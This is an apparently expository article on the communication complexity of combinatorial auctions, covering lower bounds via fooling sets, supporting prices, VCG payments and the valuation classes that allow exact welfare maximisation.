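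The same conflict arises for any two different valuations v and v′ and any number of items. Let d(S) = v(S) − v′(S), and suppose bidder 1 receives S and bidder 2 receives the rest. (If a protocol leaves items unsold, giving them to bidder 2 never lowers welfare.) Welfare is v′(M) + d(S) when bidder 1 has v and bidder 2 has the dual of v′, and v(M) − d(S) when bidder 1 has v′ and bidder 2 has the dual of v. An allocation that is optimal in both cases would have to both maximise and minimise d(S), which is possible only if d is the same for every bundle. Since d is 0 for the empty bundle, it would be 0 everywhere, and v and v′ would be the same valuation. The matched pairs are therefore a fooling set, with one member for every possible valuation.

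The hard cases are those in which every allocation is optimal, because neither bidder can tell from their own valuation that they are in such a case. If bidder 1 has valuation v, bidder 2 might have the exact dual of v, or a valuation that differs from the dual only in its value for a single bundle and makes one particular allocation better than all the others. The protocol has to rule out every such difference before it can stop.

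This is also why asking questions in several rounds does not help. Suppose an adviser who already knows both valuations writes out a proposed transcript, and each bidder only checks that they would have sent the messages attributed to them. The crossing property still holds, because each bidder checks the transcript against their own valuation alone. If both accept it in two matched pairs, they also accept it in the mixed pairs. So the adviser needs a different transcript for every matched pair, despite already knowing everything that rounds of questions could reveal, including which bundles are relevant.

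### Counting numbers and bits

Since every valuation needs its own transcript, the messages must distinguish as many cases as a full report of one bidder's valuation would. If values can be any real numbers and bidders may send real numbers as messages, they must send at least 2^m − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty bundle.

One real number can encode several others, so real numbers must be counted with care. Interleaving the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536, from which anyone can recover both. If this were allowed, one number would always be enough. Nisan and Segal exclude it by requiring that a small error in a message cause only a small error in its meaning. Interleaving fails this test because an error of a millionth in the merged number can become an error of a thousandth in one of the originals. If a million numbers were merged, the first digit of the last one would be in the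 millionth decimal place.

Segal notes that for two bidders the bound of 2^m − 1 numbers is exact. Bidder 1 can announce their whole valuation, and bidder 2 can then work out and name the best allocation. No protocol needs fewer numbers in the worst case.

To get a bound in bits, it is enough to consider bidders who value each bundle at 0 or 1, because a protocol that works for all general valuations must also work for these. Let m be even, and let bundles with fewer than m/2 items be worth 0 and bundles with more than m/2 items be worth 1. Each bundle with exactly m/2 items may be worth 0 or 1, independently of the others. Whichever values we choose, extra items never reduce value, so the result is a general valuation, and its dual has the same form.

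There are (m choose m/2) bundles with exactly m/2 items. Each can have one of two values, which gives 2 to the power (m choose m/2) valuations. Each valuation needs its own transcript, so some transcript has at least (m choose m/2) bits.

With four items there are six pairs of items and 2^6 = 64 such valuations, which gives a bound of 6 bits. Suppose v assigns 1 to the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} and 0 to the other four, and v′ differs from v only in assigning 1 to {1, 4}. If bidder 1 has v′ and bidder 2 has the dual of v, giving {1, 4} to bidder 1 and {2, 3} to bidder 2 has welfare 2, and every other allocation has welfare 1. If bidder 1 has v and bidder 2 has the dual of v′, that allocation has welfare 0, and every other one has welfare 1.

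The count leaves out valuations that do not have this special form. For four items, there are 167 valuations in total with values 0 and 1, which raises the bound from 6 bits to 8. Nisan and Segal point out that nobody has a closed formula for the full count, which is known as Dedekind's problem. For four items, 12 bits are enough, because bidder 1 can identify its valuation with 8 bits and bidder 2 can then name an allocation with 4.

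The lower bound grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to write each value. If each value can be any whole number from 0 to R, the 2002 draft shows that the bound grows by a factor of log₂(R + 1). With values from 0 to 1,023 dollars, the bound is ten times as large as with values of 0 and 1.

The next table gives the bound for 0 and 1, and the time needed to type that many bits at 200 keystrokes a minute and eight bits per keystroke.

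| Items | Minimum bits, (m choose m/2) | Typing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | one keystroke |
| 10 | 252 | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 184,756 | just under 2 hours |
| 30 | 155,117,520 | 67 days |
| 40 | 137,846,528,820 | 164 years |

The figure of 164 years is Nisan and Segal's illustration. It is a minimum for every possible protocol, whereas the 10,000 years is only the time needed to type out a complete valuation. *Communication Complexity of Auctions* (Lahaie and Dixit, 2008) approximates the minimum number of bits as √(2/πm) · 2^m when m is large. At forty items this is about an eighth of the number of bundles. Adding two more items multiplies the bound by almost four.

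A connection that carries a billion bits a second could transmit the 138 billion bits for forty items in under two and a half minutes. But for eighty items, the bound is about 10^23 bits, which would take the same connection 3.4 million years.

### Guaranteeing more than half the welfare

With two bidders, an auctioneer can guarantee half of the maximum welfare with very little communication. The auctioneer asks each bidder what the whole set of items M is worth to them and gives everything to the one with the higher value. No allocation gives a bidder more value than the whole set would, so the maximum welfare is at most v₁(M) + v₂(M), and the larger of these two values is at least half of their sum. This method can't guarantee more than half. If bidder 1 wants only A, bidder 2 wants only B, and each values their item at 10, giving both items to one bidder achieves a welfare of 10 out of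 a possible 20.

The lower bound for exact maximisation also applies to any protocol that guarantees more than half the maximum welfare. In the hard cases above, all values are 0 or 1 and each bidder values the whole set at 1, so the maximum welfare is 1 or 2. Welfare is always a whole number, so any suboptimal allocation has at most half the maximum. A protocol that guarantees more than half must therefore find an optimal allocation in every one of these cases, which takes at least (m choose m/2) bits. With forty items, guaranteeing 51% of the maximum requires about 138 billion bits, while guaranteeing 50% requires only the two bidders' values for the whole set, which is then sold to the higher bidder. With n bidders, the same sale guarantees a share of 1/n.

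The counting argument assumes that each bidder's valuation and the earlier messages fully determine the bidder's next message. In some tasks, a randomised protocol that allows a small chance of error can use fewer bits than this kind of bound requires. In Weinberg's example, two people each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether the strings are identical. The pairs of identical strings form a fooling set with 2^n members, so a deterministic protocol needs at least n bits. A randomised protocol can give the right answer with high probability using very few bits.

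Randomised protocols also need exponentially many bits to find the best allocation. *Applications to auctions and linear programming* (Harsha and Balaji, 2011) proves this using a problem called disjointness. Two people each hold a list of numbers between 1 and N and want to know whether any number is on both lists. Finding out takes a number of bits proportional to N, even with a randomised protocol.

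Harsha and Balaji turn this problem into an auction. They number the N = (m choose m/2) bundles that contain half of the items. The first person, as bidder 1, values a half-size bundle at 1 if its number is on their list. The second, as bidder 2, values a half-size bundle at 1 if the number of the bundle containing all the other items is on their list. As before, smaller bundles are worth 0 and larger ones 1. A welfare of 2 is possible only if some bundle is on both lists, in which case bidder 1 gets that bundle and bidder 2 gets the rest. So the two people could solve disjointness by running the auction protocol and then each using one more bit to say whether they got a value of 1. A short auction protocol would therefore give a short protocol for disjointness, and no such protocol exists. In a matched pair, the second list contains exactly the numbers that are missing from the first.

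### Honesty and computing power make no difference

These proofs assume that bidders follow the protocol exactly, and they don't involve payments or utilities. *Lower Bounds in Algorithmic Game Theory* (Roughgarden, 2015) points out that such bounds apply even if the participants cooperate fully. Two divisions of one company that wanted only to maximise its total profit would face the same lower bound if each knew only its own values. An auctioneer who gave up on truthful bidding but still wanted the best allocation every time would face it too.

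The bound is also independent of how hard the allocation is to compute. With single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle, the only difficulty is computation. Harsha and Balaji show this by starting from the NP-hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no link between any two of them. Let every point be a bidder and every link an item, and let each bidder value the full set of links at their point at 1. Two bidders can both win unless a link joins their points, so the best allocation picks out the largest unlinked group. An auctioneer who could quickly find the best allocation for every set of single-minded bids could therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

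Since these bidders can state their valuations briefly, an auctioneer with unlimited computing power could collect all the bids and try every possible set of winners. For general valuations, unlimited computing power would not avoid the exponential communication, because the proof lets each message be any function of the bidder's valuation, however long it takes to compute. In *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues therefore call communication a "deeper challenge" for VCG than computation.

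NP-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP, and it describes how running time grows with the number of items, without giving a figure for an auction of a particular size. The communication bound needs no unproved assumption and gives a specific minimum number of bits for every number of items m. If P = NP, the auction with single-minded bidders could be solved in polynomial time, but the minimum of 138 billion bits for forty items would still hold.

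Both results concern the worst case. Lahaie and Dixit note that auctions in several rounds may do better in practice than the bound suggests, although Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions over valuations for which even the average cost is exponential. Nisan and Segal compare their result to Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet a few reasonable conditions for all possible preferences. Researchers responded to that theorem by studying how particular rules perform when preferences are restricted. Similarly, Nisan and Segal argue, anyone who proposes a combinatorial auction should have to say for which valuations it works well. In October 2026, Qiu wrote that exact maximisation takes exponential communication for all the standard classes, including submodular valuations, except gross substitutes.

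## Why every efficient protocol reveals a price for each bundle

Economists call a protocol efficient if it always finds an allocation with the maximum welfare. In the published version of their lower bound, Nisan and Segal proved that the messages of any efficient protocol are enough to work out a price for every bundle, even if nobody quotes a price during the protocol. At these prices, no bidder would prefer a different bundle, and the seller would not earn more by allocating the items differently. The exponential bound follows because, in the hardest cases, a bidder's list of prices is as long as their whole valuation.

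### Prices that support an allocation

A price equilibrium consists of an allocation X and a price p_i(S) for every bidder i and every bundle S. It must meet two conditions:

1. Each bidder does best with their own bundle at the prices: v_i(X_i) − p_i(X_i) ≥ v_i(S) − p_i(S) for every bundle S.
2. No other allocation Y has a higher total price: Σ p_i(X_i) ≥ Σ p_i(Y_i).

Prices that meet both conditions support X. Adding the same amount to all of one bidder's prices affects neither condition, so we can always set the price of the empty bundle to zero.

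Prices may differ between bidders, and a pair of items may cost more or less than the two items separately. Some auctions need this freedom. Suppose bidder 1 wants only the pair of A and B and values it at 10, while bidder 2 values either item at 8 and gains nothing from a second. Giving both items to bidder 1 is best. If each item had one price for everyone, both prices would have to be at least 8 to keep bidder 2 from buying, and bidder 1 would have to pay 16 for a pair worth 10. A special price of 9 for the pair would suit bidder 1 but violate condition 2, because the prices of A and B sold separately would still add up to 16. Charging the two bidders different prices solves the problem:

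| Bundle | Value to bidder 1 | Price for bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Price for bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Bidder 1 gains 1 from the pair and nothing from a single item. Bidder 2 gains nothing from any bundle, so it does no worse by receiving none. The seller earns 9 and would earn at most 8 from any other allocation.

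### The proof in both directions

Supporting prices prove that an allocation is optimal. Let Y be any other allocation, and apply condition 1 to each bidder with S = Y_i. Adding up these inequalities gives

Σ v_i(X_i) − Σ p_i(X_i) ≥ Σ v_i(Y_i) − Σ p_i(Y_i)

Adding condition 2 cancels the prices and leaves Σ v_i(X_i) ≥ Σ v_i(Y_i), so X has the maximum welfare.

Conversely, every efficient protocol yields such prices. Take any transcript and the allocation X that it ends with. Usually several valuations of bidder i would have led to the same messages. Let the price of a bundle be the largest amount by which any of these valuations ranks it above the bundle that bidder i receives:

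p_i(S) = the maximum of v_i(S) − v_i(X_i) over all valuations v_i consistent with the transcript

The price of X_i is then 0. Condition 1 holds because, under any of these valuations, switching from X_i to S raises bidder i's value by no more than it raises the price.

For condition 2, consider the total price of another allocation Y. Each bidder's term is a maximum that one of their consistent valuations attains. By the crossing property, these valuations together produce the same transcript, so the protocol chooses X for them. Since the protocol is efficient, Y has at most as much welfare as X under these valuations. The total price of Y is therefore at most 0, which is the total price of X.

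The two-bit protocol for one item and values from 0 to 3 illustrates the construction. Bidder 1 says "low" or "high", and bidder 2 names the winner. The formula sets the loser's price at the highest value they might have and the winner's price at the lowest value they might have. The two prices are the same in every row of the table.

| Transcript | Possible values of bidder 1 | Possible values of bidder 2 | Price of the item |
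|---|---|---|---|
| low, 1 wins | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| low, 2 wins | 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| high, 1 wins | 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| high, 2 wins | 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |

Economists already knew that every optimal allocation has supporting prices, because each bidder's prices can be set equal to their valuation. But someone who knows all the valuations can compute an optimal allocation without using prices, and Segal notes that some standard optimisation methods never calculate them. Nisan and Segal showed that when each bidder initially knows only their own valuation, any protocol that finds an optimal allocation must also reveal supporting prices.

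### Checking an allocation and finding one

The theorem also applies to verification, the easier task of the all-knowing adviser in the previous section. The adviser may send any message, not only a transcript, provided that when every bidder accepts it based on their own valuation alone, an outsider who knows none of the valuations can conclude that the proposed allocation is optimal.

A list of supporting prices is such a message, since each bidder can check condition 1 and anyone can check condition 2. The construction above turns any other valid message into supporting prices, so no method of verification requires less communication than announcing prices.

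A lower bound for verification is also a lower bound for finding the allocation, since the transcript of any protocol that finds it can serve as the adviser's message. Finding the allocation can take far more communication than verifying it, but Segal points out that the gap is at most exponential. If b bits are enough for verification, there are at most 2^b possible messages, and the bidders can vote on them one by one until they all accept one. Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), in *The Communication Complexity of Local Search*, found an exponential gap for allocations that no transfer of a single item would improve. To check such an allocation, each bidder only has to state how much each item would add to or subtract from the value of their bundle. Finding one takes exponentially many bits, even if all valuations are submodular.

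Quoting prices can also be a poor way to search for the best allocation. Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, constructed a class of valuations for which bidders can find the best allocation by communicating a number of bits proportional to the number of items. An auctioneer who may only quote prices and ask what bidders would buy needs exponentially many questions to find it. For general valuations, however, even verifying that an allocation is optimal takes exponential communication.

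### When every allocation is equally good

Suppose all allocations have the same welfare, and let u_i(S) = v_i(S) − p_i(S) be bidder i's utility from S at the supporting prices. Condition 1 means that u_i(X_i) ≥ u_i(Y_i) for every bidder i and every allocation Y. Because X and Y have equal welfare, condition 2 becomes Σ u_i(X_i) ≤ Σ u_i(Y_i), so u_i(X_i) = u_i(Y_i) for every bidder. Each bidder therefore gets the same utility from every bundle, including the empty one, which gives zero. So p_i(S) = v_i(S) for every S.

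The matched pairs of the previous section are cases of this kind. In one, bidder 1 valued A at 3, B at 4 and the pair at 10, and bidder 2 valued them at 6, 7 and 10. If bidder 1's price for A were 2 instead of 3, bidder 1 would accept only A, but selling A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 would bring in 2 + 7 = 9, less than the 10 from selling the pair. If the price were 4, this split would bring in 11, but bidder 1 would refuse A.

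Every general valuation belongs to some matched pair, so every possible valuation must also be available as a price list.

### Hayek and ordinary markets

In most markets each good has one price, which buyers multiply by the quantity they want. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that such prices summarise knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place" that nobody could pass on in full to a planning board. Leonid Hurwicz gave the idea a mathematical form in 1960 by describing an economic system as a process in which people exchange messages, each responding according to what they know about their own tastes and resources. Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, proved that no such process that meets a continuity condition achieves efficient outcomes in exchange economies with a smaller message space than competitive markets use. Jordan (1982) showed that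 the market process is the only one of this minimal size that leaves everyone at least as well off as before trading. These results depend on how one measures the size of a message space, and Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that Mount and Reiter's result holds for some measures and fails for others.

Segal calculates that when n people with convex preferences (roughly, they like mixtures at least as much as extremes) trade m divisible goods, verifying an efficient outcome takes n(m − 1) numbers. With three people and five goods, that is twelve numbers: four prices, measured in units of the fifth good, and eight quantities. By contrast, fully describing even one person's preferences could take infinitely many numbers.

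The assumptions behind this result fail in combinatorial auctions, because the items are indivisible and may be complements. If all bidders have gross substitutes valuations, one price per item is still enough. For general valuations, Hayek was right that an efficient system must discover prices, but with two bidders, specifying those prices can require as many numbers as one bidder's full report, so using prices does not reduce communication in the worst case.

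The theorem applies only to protocols that find the best allocation with certainty. Segal's survey gives an example where allowing a small chance of error removes the need for prices. Suppose 1,000 people each value a public project at either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the project is worth building if at least 400 of them value it at 1. About 500 will, so building it without asking anyone is almost certainly right. To prove with prices that it should be built, an all-knowing adviser would have to name 400 people willing to pay 1 each. Any given list of 400 is correct with probability 2^−400, so the adviser would have to send at least 399 bits to succeed even half the time.

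### Goals other than maximum welfare

*The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends the theorem to settings without money. It replaces prices with budget sets, the sets of outcomes from which each person may choose. It proves that verifying a desirable outcome always reveals suitable budget sets if, and only if, an outcome that is desirable under each of several sets of preferences stays desirable under any new preferences that rank it at least as high as everything it matched or beat under all the old ones. Pareto efficiency, stable matching, freedom from envy and coming within a fixed amount of the maximum welfare all meet this condition, but giving an item to the person who values it least does not. Revealing budget sets can take little communication. A stable matching between firms and workers can be verified with about one bit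 for each possible firm-worker pair, even if firms have preferences over whole groups of workers.

### The additional prices that VCG needs

Supporting prices are not always enough to make bidders honest. Segal considers a protocol in which bidder 1 announces a value for the item and bidder 2 then names the winner. Bidder 1's announcement is a supporting price, but if bidder 1 had to pay it after winning, they would announce less than their true value. Under VCG, a winning bidder 1 would pay bidder 2's value, which the protocol never reveals.

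Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, showed that verifying the VCG allocation and payments takes exactly as much communication as verifying universal equilibrium prices. These prices must support, without changing, an optimal allocation both when all bidders are present and when any one of them is absent. Suppose three bidders value a single item at 10, 8 and 5. Any price from 8 to 10 supports selling it to the first bidder. If that bidder leaves, any price above 8 fails because the second bidder would not buy. Only a price of 8, the VCG payment, works in both cases.

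In general, let X be the optimal allocation with everyone present and Z the optimal allocation without bidder i. At universal prices, each other bidder j does equally well with X_j and Z_j, since both are best choices at the same prices. The difference in value between the two bundles therefore equals the difference in price, and the VCG payment of bidder i becomes

p_i = Σ_{j≠i} p_j(Z_j) − Σ_{j≠i} p_j(X_j)

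where p_i on the left is the payment and the p_j on the right are prices.

Lahaie and Parkes found that verifying the payments requires no extra communication for a single item, or for several different items if each bidder wants only one. In the second case, the lowest supporting item prices are universal and equal the VCG payments.

The payments require extra communication when there are several units of the same item. Suppose five identical units are for sale, bidder 1 values each at 10, and five other bidders want one unit each, at values of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Bidder 1 should get all five, and a single price per unit between 7 and 10 is enough to prove it. Bidder 1's VCG payment is 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 25. Proving this payment takes five numbers instead of one, because the message must specify each of the other bidders' values. If it were consistent with one bidder having a value of either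 3 or 4, for example, the payment could be 25 or 26. The increase can be larger when there are also several kinds of item. If the numbers of bidders, kinds of item and units of each kind all equal n, and all valuations satisfy the gross substitutes property, the allocation takes about n numbers and the payments about n².

For two bidders with general valuations, computing the VCG payments takes negligible extra communication. If bidder 2 names the best allocation after hearing bidder 1's full valuation, they only have to add one number, which is how much more they value the whole set of items than their own bundle. That number is bidder 1's payment. Bidder 2's payment can be calculated from bidder 1's report.

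Rerunning the auction without each bidder in turn can yield the payments, but the remaining bidders then respond to prices that affect only what somebody else pays, so they have little reason to respond carefully. Lahaie and Lubin (2025), in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, designed auctions that reach universal prices along a single path. If ordinary supporting prices take d numbers, theirs take n(n + d). In simulated loan auctions modelled on Bank of England data, the ascending version took no more rounds than an auction that finds only supporting prices, and bidders answered about a tenth as many questions as in an auction with several price paths.

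## Which valuation classes allow exact welfare maximisation

VCG needs at most n + 1 exact optimisations, so polynomial communication is enough for VCG in any class of valuations where it is enough for one optimisation. The easiest case is additive bidders, who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Each bidder reports m numbers, the auctioneer gives every item to whoever values it most, and VCG becomes a separate second-price auction for each item. Every protocol needs at least m numbers because, as Nisan and Segal note, an additive valuation is its own dual, so any two bidders with the same additive valuation form a matched pair.

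### One price per item

Additive bidders also need only short price lists. If each item's price is between its highest and second-highest values, every winner is content with their items and nobody wants anyone else's. Such prices and the allocation they support form a Walrasian equilibrium. Everyone faces the same price for each item, and a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices. The seller therefore earns the same total from every allocation that sells all the items, so it is enough to check that each bidder gets a favourite bundle at these prices.

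Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed that such prices exist whenever all bidders have gross substitutes valuations. They studied firms hiring workers, with salaries in place of prices. Paes Leme's *Gross Substitutability* restates their method for auctions. Every price starts at zero, and the first bidder starts with all the items. The bidders then take turns choosing a favourite bundle, paying the current price for items they already hold and a small increment δ more for items they take from others. The price of each item taken rises by δ.

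By a bidder's next turn, only the prices of items they do not hold can have risen. A bidder with a gross substitutes valuation therefore still has a favourite bundle that includes everything they hold, so once an item has been taken, someone always holds it. Bidders with other valuations may drop items they hold. The bidder in the first section who valued three items at 2, 2 and 4, with a cap of 4, would drop the second item after losing the first, and the second item might end up unsold.

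The process stops when no bidder wants to change. Each bidder is then within δ per item of their best choice, so welfare is within mδ of the maximum. If all values are whole dollars and mδ is below 1, the allocation is exactly optimal. But small increments make the process slow. With forty items worth up to $1,000 each and increments of 1/80 of a dollar, it may take 3.2 million price rises, and doubling the range of values doubles that number.

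Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti proved a converse in 1999. If a class contains all unit-demand valuations (where a bundle is worth only as much as its best item) and at least one valuation without the gross substitutes property, then some auction among bidders with valuations from the class has no item-price equilibrium.

### Solving the auction as a linear program

Nisan and Segal found a method in which communication grows with the number of bits in the values rather than their size. It treats the auction as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. Let v_i(S) be bidder i's value for bundle S, and let x_i(S) be the share of S that bidder i receives. The program maximises the sum of v_i(S) · x_i(S) over all bidders and bundles. For each item, the shares of all bundles containing it, added across bidders, can total at most 1. Each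 bidder's shares can also total at most 1.

If every share is 0 or 1, the solution is an ordinary allocation. Fractional shares sometimes give higher welfare. In the earlier example, bidder 1 wants only the pair of A and B, at 10, and bidder 2 wants either item, at 8. The best ordinary allocation is worth 10, but giving bidder 1 half of the pair and bidder 2 half of A and half of B is worth 5 + 4 + 4 = 13. Roughgarden (2014), in *Gross Substitutes*, explains that an item-price equilibrium exists exactly when fractional shares cannot increase welfare. By Kelso and Crawford's theorem, they cannot when bidders have gross substitutes valuations, so the program gives the true maximum welfare.

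The program has a variable for every bidder and bundle, which is too many to handle directly. Like every linear program, it has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. This dual has only n + m variables, a utility u_i for each bidder and a price p_j for each item:

minimise Σ u_i + Σ p_j, subject to u_i ≥ v_i(S) − Σ_{j in S} p_j for every bidder i and bundle S

No variable may be negative. In the example, prices of 5 and 5 and utilities of 0 and 3 sum to the minimum of 13. If bidder 1 instead values each item at 10 and the pair at 20, prices of 8 and 8 and utilities of 4 and 0 sum to 20, the welfare of selling both items to bidder 1.

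The dual still has a constraint for every bundle, but one demand query per bidder can test them all:

1. The auctioneer chooses trial prices and utilities.
2. Each bidder names a favourite bundle at the trial prices and states its value.
3. If some bidder's favourite gives them more than their trial utility, the trial breaks the constraint for that bundle, and the auctioneer rules out all trials that break it. If not, every constraint holds, because no other bundle would give any bidder more. The auctioneer then rules out all trials with a higher total.
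4. The auctioneer chooses a new trial from those that remain.

The ellipsoid method chooses the trials so that the number of rounds is polynomial in n, m and the number of bits per value. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) show in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* that demand queries can solve this linear program for any valuations. For gross substitutes, unlike valuations in general, the program's optimal value always equals the maximum welfare.

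The auctioneer now knows the maximum welfare but not an allocation that achieves it. To find one, the auctioneer tries giving the first item to each bidder in turn and recalculates the maximum each time. The maximum stays the same for at least one bidder, and one such bidder keeps the item. Repeating this for every item takes at most nm further calculations. The VCG payments take less work because W_{−i} is only a total, which can be found with one calculation that leaves out bidder i.

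Roughgarden considers the ellipsoid method impractical and values the result as a proof that the problem is tractable. The algorithm in *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) is considerably more efficient. It quotes prices, receives only the total demand for each item, and finds an equilibrium in about m such rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If every bidder reports a bundle using m bits, this takes roughly nm² bits.

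An auctioneer can maximise welfare exactly for gross substitutes bidders using only value queries, without demand queries. Paes Leme shows that a valuation is gross substitutes exactly when a greedy method, which keeps adding the item that raises utility most until none does, always finds a favourite bundle. The method can fail for the bidder with values 2, 2 and 4 and a cap of 4. At prices 0, 1 and 1.50, it takes the third item for a utility of 2.50 and stops, although the first two items together would give 3. The number of value queries in Paes Leme and Wong's fastest method grows like nm + m³. For ten bidders and forty items this expression equals 64,400, whereas each bidder has over a trillion possible bundles.

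The auctioneer should not charge the equilibrium prices, because bidders could gain by understating their demand. Consider again the bidder who values each item at 10, with a rival who values either at 8 and wants only one. At the lowest supporting prices, 8 each, bidder 1 would pay 16 and gain 4. If bidder 1 pretended to want only one item, the rival would get the other, prices of zero would support that outcome, and bidder 1 would gain 10. Under VCG, bidder 1 gets both items, pays 8 for the rival's loss, and gains 12. VCG is therefore truthful for gross substitutes bidders and needs only polynomial communication. It is truthful only in the weaker sense, however, since Dobzinski and colleagues proved that dominant strategies would require exponential communication.

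### Submodular bidders

Nisan and Segal proved that no method, with or without item prices, can always find the best allocation for submodular bidders with little communication. Their earlier argument does not carry over directly, because the dual of a submodular valuation is submodular only if both are additive. A bidder with diminishing returns loses more with each further item they give up, so a rival with the dual valuation gains more from each further item.

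Nisan and Segal therefore constructed valuations for which only an even split of the items can be optimal. Let m be even, and let

- v(S) = 2|S|/m if S has fewer than m/2 items,
- v(S) = 1 if S has more than m/2 items,
- v(S) be any number from 1 − 1/m to 1 if S has exactly m/2 items.

These valuations are submodular whatever values the half-size bundles have. Each item adds 2/m until the bundle is one item short of half size. The next item adds between 1/m and 2/m, the one after that adds between 0 and 1/m, and the rest add nothing.

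Bidder 2 has a partner valuation w that follows the same rules but has w(S) = 2 − 1/m − v(M without S) for half-size bundles. Every even split then has welfare 2 − 1/m. An uneven split gives one bidder at most m/2 − 1 items, so the total welfare is at most (1 − 2/m) + 1 = 2 − 2/m.

With four items, multiplying all values by 4 removes the fractions. A single item is then worth 2, a pair 3 or 4, and a set of three or four items 4. Suppose bidder 1 values {1, 2} and {1, 3} at 4 and the other pairs at 3.

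| Bidder 1 gets | Value to bidder 1 | Bidder 2 gets | Value to bidder 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 4 | {3, 4} | 3 | 7 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | {2, 4} | 3 | 7 |
| {1, 4} | 3 | {2, 3} | 4 | 7 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | {1, 4} | 4 | 7 |
| {2, 4} | 3 | {1, 3} | 4 | 7 |
| {3, 4} | 3 | {1, 2} | 4 | 7 |
| One item | 2 | Three items | 4 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | All four | 4 | 4 |

If bidder 1's value for {1, 4} rises to 4, the third row has welfare 8 and is the only optimum. If instead bidder 2's value for {2, 3} falls to 3, the third row has welfare 6 and is no longer optimal. Bidder 1 cannot know bidder 2's value for {2, 3}, and bidder 2 cannot know bidder 1's value for {1, 4}.

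By the same crossing argument as for general valuations, two matched pairs, (v, w) and (v′, w′), can share a transcript only if v and v′ differ by the same amount on every half-size bundle.

Adding one equation, for example fixing the value of one half-size bundle at 1, excludes such a constant difference. This leaves (m choose m/2) − 1 free values, and each choice of those values requires its own transcript. If each value can be only 1 − 1/m or 1, there are 2 to the power (m choose m/2) − 1 matched pairs, so some transcript has at least (m choose m/2) − 1 bits. This minimum is 5 bits for four items and 137,846,528,819 bits for forty, in each case one bit fewer than the minimum for general valuations.

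The bound also applies to protocols that guarantee welfare very close to the maximum. In these cases all values are multiples of 1/m and the maximum is at most 2, so a suboptimal allocation loses at least 1/m, or at least 1/(2m) of the maximum. A protocol that guarantees more than 1 − 1/(2m) of the maximum must therefore find the exact optimum in every such case. With forty items, guaranteeing more than 98.75% of the maximum takes as many bits in these cases as finding the exact optimum.

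This rules out any scheme that guarantees a share of 1 − ε of the maximum welfare with communication polynomial in both m and 1/ε, because setting ε = 1/(4m) would guarantee a share above 1 − 1/(2m) with communication polynomial in m alone. An auction that raises item prices in steps of ε uses communication proportional to nm/ε, so it cannot guarantee a share of 1 − ε for submodular bidders. Nisan and Segal could not exclude schemes whose communication is polynomial in m for each fixed ε but grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε, although later work summarised by Qiu and colleagues excluded those too.

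The bound does not apply to gross substitutes bidders because their values for half-size bundles are not independent of one another. In the four-item example, bidder 1 values {1, 2} at 4 but {1, 4} and {2, 4} at only 3. Suppose item 3 is too expensive to buy and items 1, 2 and 4 cost $1.50, $1.50 and $1.25. Bidder 1 then buys items 1 and 2 for a utility of $1. If the price of item 1 rises to $2.50, the best purchase is item 4 alone, with a utility of $0.75. Bidder 1 therefore drops item 2 although its price has not changed, which violates gross substitutes.

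XOS and subadditive valuations include all the submodular ones, so the bound applies to them too.

### Identical items

When all the items are identical, a valuation needs only m numbers, one for each quantity. Units may still be complements, as for a factory that needs a minimum quantity to operate. The dual of such a valuation also depends only on quantity, so the matched-pair argument applies, and Nisan and Segal conclude that exact maximisation takes at least m numbers. With two bidders, m numbers are enough. The amount of communication is polynomial in m, but an auction of a million units would need a million numbers.

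Approximate welfare maximisation takes far less communication. Suppose two bidders compete for a million units and round their values to the nearest hundredth of the higher bidder's value for the whole lot. A rounded valuation rises in at most 100 steps, and 20 bits per step are enough to specify the quantity at which it occurs. Each bidder therefore sends at most about 2,000 bits, and rounding loses at most 2% of the maximum welfare. For any fixed precision, the length of the report grows only like log m, where m is the number of units. Halving the error doubles the number of steps, so high precision still takes a lot of communication. Guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(4m) of the maximum welfare takes at least m − 1 bits, even with two bidders. If a good is infinitely divisible, exact maximisation takes infinitely many numbers, but a finite message is enough for any fixed error under a mild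 smoothness condition.

If no bidder values a further unit more than the previous one, exact welfare maximisation also takes little communication, because one price per unit is enough. The auctioneer names a price, and each bidder replies with the number of units they value above it. If they ask for more units than there are, the next price is higher, and otherwise it is lower. With ten bidders, a million units, and unit values in whole cents up to $10.23, the auctioneer can find the lowest price at which there are enough units by naming ten well-chosen prices. Each reply takes 20 bits, so the replies take 2,000 bits in total. Any units left over go to bidders who value them at exactly that price. Dobzinski and colleagues give the amount of communication needed in general as polynomial in n and log m.

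### Single-minded bidders

A single-minded bidder wants one particular bundle, so the items in it are strong complements. If there are m items, the bidder can still describe the whole valuation using m bits for the bundle and one number for its value. With forty items and 30-bit values, a thousand bidders send 70,000 bits in total, less than nine kilobytes.

This saving in communication does not depend on item prices. Suppose three bidders want {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively, and each would pay 2 for their bundle. Any two of the bundles overlap, so the best allocation is worth 2. A fractional allocation that gives each bidder half of their bundle, counted at half its value, is worth 3, so no item prices support the optimum. The bidders can still reveal the optimum with three short messages.

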